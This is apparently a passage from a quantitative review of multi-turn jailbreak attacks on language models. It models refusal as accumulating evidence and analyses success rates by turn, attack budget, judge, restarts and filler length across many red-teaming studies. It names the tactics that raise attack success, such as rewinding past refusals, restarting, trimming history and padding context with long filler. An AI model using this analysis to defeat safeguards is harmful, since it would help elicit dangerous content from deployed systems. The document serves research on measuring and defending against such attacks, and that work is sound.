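Reasoning can also bias a model's beliefs. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's starting belief predicts which way that belief moves during reasoning, which it should not do under the martingale property. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, higher starting beliefs went with larger upward moves. On questions of opinion, a belief that started 40 points higher rose by about four points more at each reasoning step. Random error in measuring the starting belief would produce the opposite pattern. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, and they received no new evidence while they reasoned. A model with this bias might keep refusing for longer than the theory predicts, and then be harder to return to refusing once it had complied.

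### What each failure does to the number of turns

A model that gives evidence too little weight takes more turns to reach the crossing point than the theory predicts, and one that gives it too much weight takes fewer. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) found that models consistently discount older evidence, as if they multiplied it by a factor below 1 at every step. How this changes the number of turns depends on whether the model also discounts its prior. The table assumes prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and messages worth 0.5 nats each.

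| How the model updates | Turns to even odds |
|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 14 |
| Counts evidence at half its value | 28 |
| Counts evidence at twice its value | 7 |
| Loses 5% of past evidence each turn, keeps the prior | 23 |
| Loses 10% of past evidence each turn, keeps the prior | never |
| Loses 5% of past evidence and of the prior each turn | 10 to 11 |

In the fifth row, the remembered evidence can never exceed 5 nats, so a model with a deficit of 6.91 nats never crosses the threshold, however long the conversation lasts. In the last row, the prior fades along with the evidence, and the model crosses sooner than a Bayesian would. The rows in which the prior persists might be more realistic, because safety training is stored in the model's parameters, which a conversation doesn't change. But if the prior depends partly on instructions at the start of the prompt, it could fade like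 any other text. None of these studies measured which happens.

Sensitivity to order is the biggest problem for the calculation because it means a message has no fixed evidential value. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave models the same observations in different orders and got different final predictions, whereas a standard statistical model reaches the same prediction regardless of order. In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models came close to Bayes' rule overall, but that the probability of a conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. The drop persisted when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule.

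## How many turns do multi-turn attacks take in practice?

In studies from 2026 that counted turns, the average attack took between about 1.2 and 4.5 turns, depending on the study. These averages depend as much on the attacker as on the model being attacked. The figures published for the newest models are measured in units other than turns.

### Tests of the newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test in which automated attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI ran it without the released product's classifiers and other safeguards. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that withstands 99% of independent attempts would pass at a budget of 100 only 37% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did better than OpenAI's earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training.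 Each attempt is a complete attack, so the test measures how risk grows with repeated attacks and does not show how many turns an attack takes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of Mythos 5.1, gives separate results for single requests and for conversations in which another Claude model plays the user. On child safety, without a system prompt or production safeguards, the model responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 84% of conversations. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product, the figures were 99.98% and 100%.

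The 16-point gap doesn't measure the effect of extra turns, because the two tests use different grading rules, and a single lapse anywhere in a conversation counts as a failure. Anthropic's policy experts also read transcripts from several risk areas and found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, as one would expect if evidence were building up. It also sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, which requires no such build-up.

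To test offensive cybersecurity, Anthropic gives an automated attacker 400 calls to the model and lets it rewind to an earlier point in the conversation. Claude Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Claude Fable 5 in this test. The security company Gray Swan ran its own attacker in chat with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries, and got useful information on two of them, both dual-use.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found many more successes against the same model and recorded when each occurred. One automated attack, which revises its prompt after each failure, succeeded 670 times against Claude Fable 5.1, and 364 of those successes (54%) came at the first step. Against Claude Fable 5, 247 of its 477 successes (52%) came at the first step. New successes were much rarer by the third step. The strongest attack on Claude Fable 5.1 involved no revision. A revision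 is not a further turn of dialogue, so these figures can't show whether evidence accumulates across turns, but they do show that an attack doesn't always need many steps to work.

### Success after each round

*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, March 2026) reports success rates by turn for smaller models. It tested nine open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters on 989 requests related to financial misconduct. When a request failed, an attacker model continued the conversation for up to five turns and stopped at the first success. An attempt counted as a success only if at least two of three judge models agreed. The table treats the single-turn test as the first round.

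| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | 95.9% | 98.2% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 53.3% | 76.3% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.4% | 65.0% | 72.2% | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Most of Qwen3-32B's 99.5% success rate came from the first message, which succeeded 88.5% of the time. The models ran under a system prompt that encouraged compliance, which probably raised the first-round figures. Further turns made more difference to Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, whose rate rose by 43 points. These curves are cumulative, so they would rise even if each turn were just another independent chance to succeed.

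The curves also show that the average number of turns to success can mislead, because it leaves out conversations in which the model never gave way. Qwen3-30B-A3B was much harder to shift than Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, still withstanding 20% of requests after five rounds, compared with 4% for Nemotron. Yet its average successful round was 1.6, compared with 1.7 for Nemotron, which makes Qwen3 look slightly easier to shift.

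Dimino and colleagues also conclude that harmful answers became more severe in later rounds. But their severity score averages over all requests, so it worsens whenever more requests succeed, even if the harmful answers are no more severe than before.

### How long successful attacks are

*PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful attacks took a median of 1 turn and a mean of 1.20 to 1.37 turns across four models, with 543 prompts per model. This is hard to reconcile with a slow accumulation of evidence. In the earlier example with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, where each turn multiplied the odds by five, the probability of U after one turn was only 0.5%. For the first message to succeed so often, either the prior must be much higher for these requests or one message must supply most of the missing evidence. However, the attacker was trained to succeed early, so its conversations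 are better evidence of the smallest number of turns an attacker needs than of how a typical conversation develops.

Other attackers take longer. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports an average of 2.77 turns per attack with one training method and 2.65 with an improved one, which also raised the success rate from 72.4% to 77.5%. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), successful attacks took about 4.5 turns on average. Better attacker training can evidently shorten attacks on the same target, so the number of turns depends on the attacker as well as the target.

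*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 10,389 scripted dialogues of two to six turns. The dialogues succeeded more often than single-turn prompts with the same aims, and the gap widened with the number of turns. In the five categories where single-turn prompts succeeded least often, six-turn dialogues raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

Dialogue length may explain only part of this gap, because a different system wrote the single-turn prompts. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-turn results also exaggerates the improvement, because some of those results were probably low by chance. The range of two to six turns comes from the benchmark's design, so it doesn't show how many turns a model can withstand. The generator received a target length before it wrote each dialogue, and the researchers kept the dialogues that worked in trials.

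Conversations written by people can be much longer. In 2024, human red-teamers succeeded on over 70% of the requests they tried from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Song and colleagues list the conversations in the resulting data set as 2 to 34 turns long.

### The effect of the budget and the judge

In *MT-JailBench* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues ran five published attacks on the same 159 HarmBench requests under two budgets. The larger budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 interactions with the target. The smaller allowed ten, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They scored the attacks first with each method's own judge, then with a stricter rule under which three judges all had to agree. The table gives the results for GPT-5, a 2025 model.

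| Attack | Up to 50 interactions, own judge | Up to 10, own judge | Up to 50, three judges | Up to 10, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack looked strongest under the original conditions but came third under the strictest ones, where its success rate was one-seventh as high. The smaller budget hardly affected Foot-In-The-Door, but about five-sixths of its successes disappeared when all three judges had to agree. Neither change had much effect on Crescendo. Under the strictest conditions, Crescendo succeeded 67.3% of the time on GPT-4o, an older model, compared with 18.3% on GPT-5.

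The extra successes with a larger budget may come from restarts, which return the model to its initial state, so they don't show that long conversations make the model more likely to comply.

Judges can disagree just as much about scripted dialogues. Song and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and measured a success rate of 83.3% with Llama Guard as the judge and 26.6% with GPT-4o-mini. With ten tries per dialogue, the rates were 96.8% and 77.9%. People also checked a sample of this model's replies. Llama Guard had marked 60% of those they considered harmless as harmful, while the GPT-based judge agreed with the human verdict only 13% of the time.

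The measured success rate also depends on which turn is judged. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) scored every turn of conversations produced by four multi-turn attacks on five models. Of the conversations in which the attack succeeded at some turn, between 3.9% and 37.5% ended with a reply that the same judge scored as a failure, depending on the attack, the judge and the set of requests. At 37.5%, an attack that succeeded at some turn in 80% of conversations would have a success rate of 50% if only the last reply were scored.

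These reversals don't fit well with the simplest version of the evidence theory, in which a compliant reply makes further compliance more likely. But the attacker may have moved on to a different request, or the judge may have been wrong about one of the replies.

Judging every turn gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. *ATTCK-R* puts the rate of serious false positives at about 5% and concludes that about 95% of its reported successes are genuine. That doesn't follow, because the share of reported successes that are false also depends on how often attacks really succeed. If the 5% applies independently to each turn, a five-turn conversation with no real success has a 23% chance of containing at least one false one. About 18% of reported successes would then be false if attacks really succeed in half of all conversations, and about 81% if they succeed in only 5%.

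### Turns, queries and attempts

The studies also count different things.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 1.20 to 1.37 | The turn at which a successful conversation succeeded |
| *Not All Turns Matter* | 2.65 to 2.77 | Turns per attack |
| *ATTCK-R* | about 4.5 | Turns in attacks reported as successful |
| Dimino and colleagues | up to 5 | Rounds, with each request leaving the test once it succeeds |
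| Song and colleagues | 2 to 6 | Turns in a script whose length was set in advance |
| Zhang and colleagues | up to 10 or 50 | All interactions with the target, including retries and, with the larger budget, restarts |
| *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* | over half of successes at step 1 | Revisions of a prompt |
| Anthropic | up to 400 | All calls to the target, including those discarded by rewinding |
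| OpenAI | n | Complete multi-turn attacks |

Suppose an attacker abandons two conversations after five turns each, succeeds on the fourth turn of a third, and tries three versions of every message. Different studies could report this as 4 turns, 14 turns, 42 queries or 3 attempts.

For the evidence theory, the relevant number is 4, because the model's final reply depends only on the text in its current history. The other 38 queries still matter because the attacker used them to choose that text. A retry that deletes the preceding refusal also deletes that refusal's evidence for W. In the earlier example with a deficit of 13.8 nats, removing the refusals lowered the crossing point from 35 turns to 14. An attacker who can rewind could therefore shorten the successful conversation by more than half with the same model and messages.

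### What the formulas would need

If the model reached even odds after a measured number of turns, dividing the prior deficit by that number gives the evidence that each turn must have provided.

| Prior probability of U | Crossing after 1.2 turns | After 2.7 turns | After 4.5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.8 nats per turn | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 in a million | 11.5 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 in a billion | 17.3 | 7.7 | 4.6 |

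At half a nat per turn, the earlier estimates for these priors were 14 to 41 turns, far above the measured averages. At 2 nats per turn, they were 3.5 to 10 turns, which overlaps with the upper end of the measured range. The averages therefore suggest that an effective attacker's messages carry several nats each, or that the prior for many test requests is well above 1 in 1,000. The second explanation clearly applies to the financial requests, where the first message succeeded more than half the time on every model tested.

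A turn could plausibly carry several nats of evidence. A turn that carries 3.1 nats is about 22 times as probable under U as under W, and Wolf and colleagues estimated that a single ill-behaved sentence carries about 20 nats on Llama 2 13B. But an attacker's early messages often look harmless, so they may carry much less evidence than an openly ill-behaved sentence.

The values in the table are also rough. They overstate the evidence per turn if a model complies by chance before the crossing point, and so does leaving out the conversations where the attack never succeeded. Forgetting matters less over such short conversations. A model that loses 5% of past evidence each turn still has about 90% of the total after five turns that each add the same amount.

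Testing the formula would require measuring the prior log-odds for each request, the evidence in each user message and the counter-evidence in the model's own refusals, all independently of the turn counts. Otherwise, the parameters could be chosen to fit an average of one turn or of forty. Researchers have estimated some of these quantities on small or older open-weight models, such as Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, but none of the attack studies above reports them for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or any other current frontier model.

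## Do later turns succeed because evidence builds up or because there are more attempts?

Each turn gives an attack another chance to succeed, so a higher success rate over several turns doesn't by itself show that evidence builds up. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack succeeded 35% of the time with a single turn and 86% of the time within five. The paper attributes the difference to gradual steering and the weakening of the model's defences. But if five independent attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time.

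That calculation uses the earlier formula for fresh attempts, 1 − (1 − h)^T, where T is the number of turns and h is the hazard, the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour at a given turn if it has not done so before. The formula assumes that h is the same at every turn.

If evidence accumulates, the hazard within each conversation should rise. In the earlier example, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and turns that each multiply the odds by five, the probability of U is 0.5% after one turn and 38% after four. If we treat that probability as the hazard, the hazard is far from constant.

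### Easy requests drop out first

The pooled hazard at each turn is the number of successes divided by the number of requests still unanswered. It can be misleading because it may fall even when no request becomes harder. Suppose half of all requests have a hazard of 50% at every turn and the other half have a hazard of 1%. Most of the easy requests succeed early, so the hard ones make up a growing share of the rest, and the pooled hazard falls from 25.5% at the first turn to 4.0% at the fifth.

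| Turn | Easy requests among those remaining (constant hazards) | Pooled hazard if hazards are constant | Pooled hazard if every request gains 0.5 nats a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 34% | 17.4% | 22.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 11% | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 6% | 4.0% | 7.8% |

In the last column, the pooled hazard falls even though the log-odds of success rise by half a nat per turn for every request, so a falling pooled hazard doesn't rule out accumulation. A rising pooled hazard is more informative because a mixture of constant hazards can't produce one.

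Dimino and colleagues report success rates by round, which allow this check. On Qwen3-32B, the pooled hazard fell in every round, from 88.5% to about 44%. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it fell from 59% to 14% in the second round, then rose to 21% in the third. The rise is about two and a half standard errors, which is suggestive but weak evidence, because a rise could have appeared by chance at any of a dozen points across the four models' curves. The attacker also wrote new messages in each round, so the third-round messages may have been better.

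Differences in difficulty between requests also complicate the *AutoAdv* comparison. Five independent tries with an average success rate of 35% reach 88% only if every request is equally hard. If instead 35% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, five tries still give 35%. The measured 86% therefore means that either the requests were very alike or later turns were more likely to succeed than the first, and we can't tell which from the two published rates.

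The same problem affects estimates of how much a refusal matters. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports an average success rate of 54.7% after five turns, but only 6.64% when the model refused the first message, which happened in 29% of conversations. The success rate in the other conversations must have been about 74%. The paper attributes the lower rate after a refusal to the refusal staying in the context, but requests that draw an immediate refusal are probably harder to begin with, which may explain part of the gap.

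A fairer comparison keeps the request the same. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests, either directly or after an invented history in which the assistant had twice accepted or twice refused the same request. The models complied 75.3% of the time when asked directly, 57.8% after the refusals and 81.0% after the acceptances. History therefore matters, but the refusals lowered compliance by only 17.5 percentage points, compared with a gap of nearly 70 points in the multilingual study. Differences in difficulty probably explain much of that larger gap, although the set-ups differ.

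The two refusals lowered the log-odds by 0.80 nats, and the two acceptances raised them by 0.34. Bayes' rule predicts that refusals will have the larger effect. These models usually comply with such requests, so a refusal is more surprising and should carry more evidence.

### How repeated attempts produce a power law

A Beta distribution with shape parameters r and s lets the hazard take any value between 0 and 1, which suits real requests because they don't fall into two groups. The density of requests with hazard h is proportional to h^(r−1) × (1 − h)^(s−1). If each request's hazard stays constant, the share still unsuccessful after T attempts follows in four steps.

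1. A request with hazard h survives T attempts with probability (1 − h)^T.
2. Multiplying the density by this probability gives h^(r−1) × (1 − h)^(s+T−1). The hazards of the surviving requests therefore follow another Beta distribution, with s + T in place of s.
3. The mean of a Beta distribution is r/(r + s), so the pooled hazard at attempt T + 1 is r/(r + s + T).
4. The surviving share is the product of one minus each of these hazards. It equals Γ(r + s)Γ(s + T) / [Γ(s)Γ(r + s + T)], where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For large T, this approaches a constant times T^(−r).

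With r = 0.5 and s = 1.5, the average hazard is 25% at the first attempt and 8.3% at the fifth. 45% of requests survive five attempts, and 11% survive 100. If every request had a hazard of 25%, 24% would survive five attempts and practically none would survive 100. Beyond 100 attempts, quadrupling the number of attempts halves the share of requests that survive. Only r affects the exponent of this decline, because it determines how many requests have hazards close to zero.

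Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this kind of averaging to explain why repeated attempts reduce failures more slowly than expected. Earlier studies of mathematics problems and repeated attacks had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. (Once most requests have succeeded, this quantity is nearly the share that have not.) For any single request, however, the chance that every attempt fails should fall exponentially if the attempts are independent.

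Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, and each one followed an exponential. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of single-attempt success rates p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. Distributions of this type fitted the data well once they had a third parameter for the highest success rate, which was often only 0.01 or 0.1. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose failures fell faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, leaving no extremely hard requests to slow the average decline.

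They also proposed predicting the exponent from the distribution of success rates instead of fitting a line to the average curve. On synthetic data, this reduced the relative error about tenfold. On real data, the two methods agreed less closely for attacks than for mathematics.

Each attempt in these experiments started afresh, so a power law in the number of attempts is not evidence that a model is gradually shifting.

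### The trap model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. His model borrows from the physics of glasses, in which a particle must cross random energy barriers to escape from a trap. Each request b has a fixed barrier α, and each random alteration a of its text adds another barrier η. The probability of an unsafe reply is

p = min(1, exp(−α − η/T)),

where T is the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Across requests, α follows a normal distribution. For each request, η follows an exponential distribution whose rate varies log-normally between requests. Two means, two spreads and a correlation complete the model.

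Averaging over alterations gives each request an effective barrier, which is the negative logarithm of its success rate per attempt. These barriers are approximately normally distributed, so the success rates are approximately log-normal. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. As attempts increase, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded therefore falls more and more steeply, instead of following a power law with a fixed exponent.

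Biroli tested this on five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. He then fitted the statistical model to data from at most 100 alterations per request and used it to predict survival at up to 10,000 alterations. On two Qwen2.5 models, its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for a law based on the Beta distribution.

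In the fits, the effective barrier also varied between requests, with a standard deviation of 1.76 nats on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Three or four turns would contribute about that much at half a nat each. An analyst who ignores this variation could easily mistake it for a change over time, or miss a real change.

Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually becomes an exponential. Biroli argues that this happens because of the size of the data set. The average over P requests is a sum of P exponentials, and after enough attempts only the hardest request contributes noticeably. The surviving share is then about (1 − p)^N / P, where p is that request's success rate per attempt and N is the number of attempts. If p is 1%, the hardest request begins to dominate after roughly 100 attempts.

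When Biroli drew random subsets of his requests, the switch came later in larger subsets, as the argument predicts. Any finite benchmark must show this pattern if every request has some chance of success. The argument would also explain the Llama 3 8B exception, but it doesn't prove that every reported switch has this cause.

The timing also depends on the judge. For Qwen2.5 3B, the hardest request succeeds after about 100 attempts under a lenient judge, but the predicted number under a stricter judge is about 20,000. A person who checked the results blind found that 14% of the lenient judge's successes were harmful, compared with 79% of the stricter judge's. The predictions were still accurate with the stricter judge's labels, but the fitted barriers were higher.

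The trap model covers independent alterations of a prompt and excludes attacks that respond to earlier replies. It gives a baseline for repeated attempts without accumulated evidence, and a theory of conversation would have to explain the results better than that baseline does.

### Survival models of longer interactions

Survival analysis offers a way to remove the differences between requests. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, tested AI agents that can use tools on 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. An automated attacker tried up to ten plans per task, with up to ten turns for each plan. To measure the effect of language, the group used a Cox model,

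hazard for task i = baseline for task i × exp(β·x),

where x describes the conditions and β their effects. Each task has its own baseline, so the model compares languages within the same task. On Qwen3-Next, for example, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English.

This analysis measures time in plans rather than turns, and its flexible baseline absorbs any rise or fall in the hazard as attempts accumulate, so it can't show whether the hazard grows during a conversation. The group's main comparison can't show this either. On a scale of task completion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16.0 after a single prompt, 28.0 with five plans and 32.3 with up to ten, but the ten-plan score reflects both longer conversations and the selection of the best result from many attempts.

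In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) modelled failure turn by turn. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 700 questions from 39 subjects. When a model's first answer was correct, they challenged it in up to eight follow-up messages, for example by appealing to expertise or suggesting a wrong answer. A model failed at the first turn where it abandoned its correct answer. This is a failure under social pressure, but it isn't compliance with a harmful request.

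The data covered 36,951 turns. The covariates were the model, subject, difficulty and message length, plus three measures of "drift", calculated from numerical representations of meaning:

- the change from one user message to the next
- the distance between the conversation so far and the new message
- the total of all changes between successive messages up to that point

Abrupt changes between messages had the largest effect. For GPT-4o, their hazard ratio was about 4.7, and a second type of statistical model estimated that they multiplied the time to failure by about 0.15. Cumulative drift appeared protective, multiplying the time to failure by 1.4 to 2.6 across the models.

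Neither result shows that evidence accumulates. Two of the eight kinds of follow-up named a wrong answer, which would change the wording and could also mislead the model, so abrupt drift may partly measure the type of message. Cumulative drift can only grow with each turn, so if the totals stop when a model fails, longer conversations will have larger totals for that reason alone. Li and colleagues also describe the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds against at least 7.8 for low-risk ones, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

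They concluded that the risk accelerates, partly because the time-stretching models predicted late failures much better than the Cox models. At the eighth round, the prediction error was 0.45 for the basic Cox model and 0.000 for one of the time-stretching models. Yet 52 of the 140 conversations in their test of a risk monitor survived all eight rounds, and no realistic model could have predicted perfectly which ones would. The zero more likely comes from how the calculation treats conversations that reach the eight-round limit. The models also have no separate baseline for each question, so undetected differences in difficulty between questions can still distort the estimated hazard.

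### The attacker learns as well

A third reason a hazard can rise is that an attacker who sees the replies can write better messages, even if the target starts afresh each time. *Bits Leaked per Query* measured this learning in attacks meant to obtain harmful answers, extract a hidden system prompt or recover text that a model had been trained to forget. The attacker saw the answer either alone or with token probabilities, the model's written reasoning, or both. Attacks typically needed about a thousand queries with answers alone, about a hundred with probabilities and a few dozen with the full reasoning.

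In the paper's minimum number of queries, log(1/ε)/I, the leaked information I is the mutual information between a reply and the hidden property. The proof of this minimum fails for a yes-or-no property. Such a property contains at most one bit, and with even prior odds Fano's inequality gives

N × I ≥ 1 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

N is the number of queries, and H(ε) is the uncertainty that an attacker with error rate ε may still have. For an error rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.92 bits, and it never exceeds 1 bit however small ε becomes. The proof replaces H(ε) with log₂(1/ε), an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, and then uses log₂(1/ε) as a lower limit on the information the attacker must gather.

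The earlier counterexample, in which a reply reveals the property outright, also holds when replies are imperfect. If each reply is right 99% of the time, a single query is enough for an error rate of 1%. But each reply carries 0.92 bits, so the paper's formula gives a minimum of 7.2 queries for that error rate.

The correct bound uses the KL divergence D between the replies expected under the two answers, in three steps.

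1. By Wald's identity, the expected total evidence is the expected number of queries times D. If the attacker can choose between queries, D is the largest divergence that any of them offers.
2. Reducing all the replies to a final decision can't increase the divergence. The attacker decides "yes" with probability at least 1 − ε if the answer is yes and at most ε if it is no, so the decision alone has a divergence of at least (1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε).
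3. The expected number of queries is therefore at least (1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε) / D.

At an error rate of 1%, the numerator is 4.50 nats, the same as in the earlier example of a sequential probability ratio test. If replies are right 99% of the time, D is also 4.50 nats, so the bound correctly gives one query.

For replies that each reveal little, the mutual information is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so at an error rate of 1% the correct minimum is about 1.1/I, with I in nats, while the paper's formula gives 4.6/I. The minimum is still inversely proportional to I, but the paper's figure is about four times too high, which would make a system look safer than it is. The paper's appendix defines "mutual information" as an expected log-likelihood ratio, which is a KL divergence, and under that definition the formula is nearly right. When the target is one of K possible texts, such as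 a system prompt, a valid minimum is [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1]/I, which depends mainly on how many texts are possible.

The experiments don't depend on the proof, so the slopes near −1 for adaptive attacks still stand. According to the paper, none of these slopes differed significantly from −1, although its results include a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. That is the smallest of the model's three p-values, and one value that low among 21 tests is not surprising. The information estimates are less certain because they come from a small trained network that gives only lower bounds.

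For harmful answers, the query count measured how long the attacker took to find a prompt that worked, not how long it took to learn a fixed yes-or-no fact. *Not All Turns Matter* describes one of the same adaptive methods as hiding its history from the target, so the target's log-odds start from the same prior each time.

### Fresh restarts against continued conversations

An experiment that separates the three explanations would use the same requests and the same number of queries in four conditions.

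| | Attacker adapts to replies | Messages fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Target sees the earlier turns** | Evidence can build up and the attacker can learn | Only evidence can build up |
| **Target starts afresh for every message** | Only the attacker can learn | Only the number of attempts matters |

If evidence builds up, the hazard should rise faster when the target has a memory (top row) than when it doesn't (bottom row). If the attacker's learning is responsible, the hazard should rise whenever the attacker can learn (left column), whether or not the target has a memory. Researchers would have to run each request several times to estimate its hazard, judge every reply the same way and count every retry. Detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 30% takes about 290 independent conversations per condition.

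The messages would also need to make sense on their own. A follow-up that refers to an earlier answer may fail in a new conversation just because that answer is missing.

Several studies use parts of this design. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) asked models identical questions in the same order, either in one conversation or in a new conversation for each question. It ran 200 sessions but counted recurring motifs in the answers instead of harmful compliance. *Not All Turns Matter* gave multi-turn attacks up to five turns and adjusted single-turn attacks to use a similar number of queries. But the attackers differed, so a gap between their results would not isolate the effect of the target's memory.

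*Automating Deception* (2025) compared attack success rates with and without the conversation history. On requests about illegal activities, GPT-4o Mini's rate rose from 0.70% to 33.50% when the history was present. Reaching the higher rate through repetition alone would take 58 independent attempts at the lower rate, so extra attempts alone are an unlikely explanation. But the effect wasn't general. Claude 3 Haiku's rate rose by one percentage point, Gemini 2.5 Flash's was only 0.10% even with history, and for some GPT models history reduced the success of requests for offensive content.

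Yang and colleagues also found that a longer history can make a model more cautious. On 75 cybersecurity requests, compliance fell from 74.2% when they asked directly to 57.2% after a dialogue that approached the task in stages. Of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that remained compliant. This is consistent with a model using its history as evidence, but here most of the evidence favoured refusal.

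Restarts can also account for much of an attack's success. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues repeated whole attacks, either keeping the same strategy and relying on random differences between runs or using a new strategy for every run. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and the two approaches eventually did about equally well.

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) came closer to the experiment above. It removed the earliest user messages from successful multi-turn attacks and replayed the rest in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages that reproduces the original result. For 111 successful five-turn attacks, it averaged 51% of the messages. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone. The early turns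 may still have helped the attacker discover what to ask, but the final messages often worked without them.

Some of this shortening could come from repeated attempts, since each shorter version is another chance to succeed. Suppose each version is replayed once and has a 20% chance of success, however many messages it keeps. Among attacks that at least one replay reproduces, the average horizon would then be 72% of the messages for two-turn attacks and 51% for five-turn attacks. The measured averages were 73% and 68% for two-turn attacks by two different methods, and 51% for five-turn attacks. These results are compatible with the earlier messages making no difference, but they don't prove it.

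Wei and colleagues then gave failed five-turn attacks five more turns, starting from one of three histories. The table shows how many percentage points the extra turns added to the success rate, averaged over six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| History kept | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| The whole failed conversation | 8.8 | 14.2 |
| Everything up to its most successful turn | 10.5 | 14.2 |
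| Only the messages needed to recover that turn's result | 17.4 | 19.2 |

The shortest history worked best for every model and both attacks. If success depended on the total length of the conversation, the longest history should have worked best. The evidence theory can explain the result if the discarded turns contained refusals or other text that favoured W. But finding the shorter history takes extra replays, and each replay randomly samples new replies. Unless those replays counted towards the five turns, part of the advantage may also come from the extra attempts.

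## Does the content of earlier text matter, or only its length and order?

In the evidence theory, irrelevant text is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it adds nothing to the log-odds, however long it is. Text that demonstrates the unwanted behaviour should add the most. If each message's contribution doesn't depend on the messages before it, the total is the same in any order. Each of these predictions fails in at least one experiment, although the theory can explain some of the failures.

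### Harmful, harmless and meaningless filler

Kim and colleagues filled prompts with up to 128,000 tokens of different kinds of material and then made one of 50 harmful requests. The table shows compliance rates for three of the six models with the full 128,000 tokens of filler.

| Filler | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 10% | 2% |
| Harmful example exchanges | 85% | 87% | 0% |
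| Harmless example exchanges | 33% | 71% | 2% |
| Meaningless example exchanges | 76% | 10% | 4% |
| Published essays | 15% | 68% | 0% |
| Meaningless prose | 95% | 18% | 5% |
| One harmless exchange, repeated | 85% | 8% | 1% |

They conclude that length is the main factor, and the first column supports this. Meaningless prose, which should carry no evidence, worked better on Llama 3.1 70B than hundreds of harmful examples. The number of examples also mattered little on this model once the prompt was full: 128 long harmful examples succeeded 88% of the time, 512 medium ones 85% and 2,048 short ones 80%. This second result is compatible with the evidence theory, since a longer example can carry more evidence.

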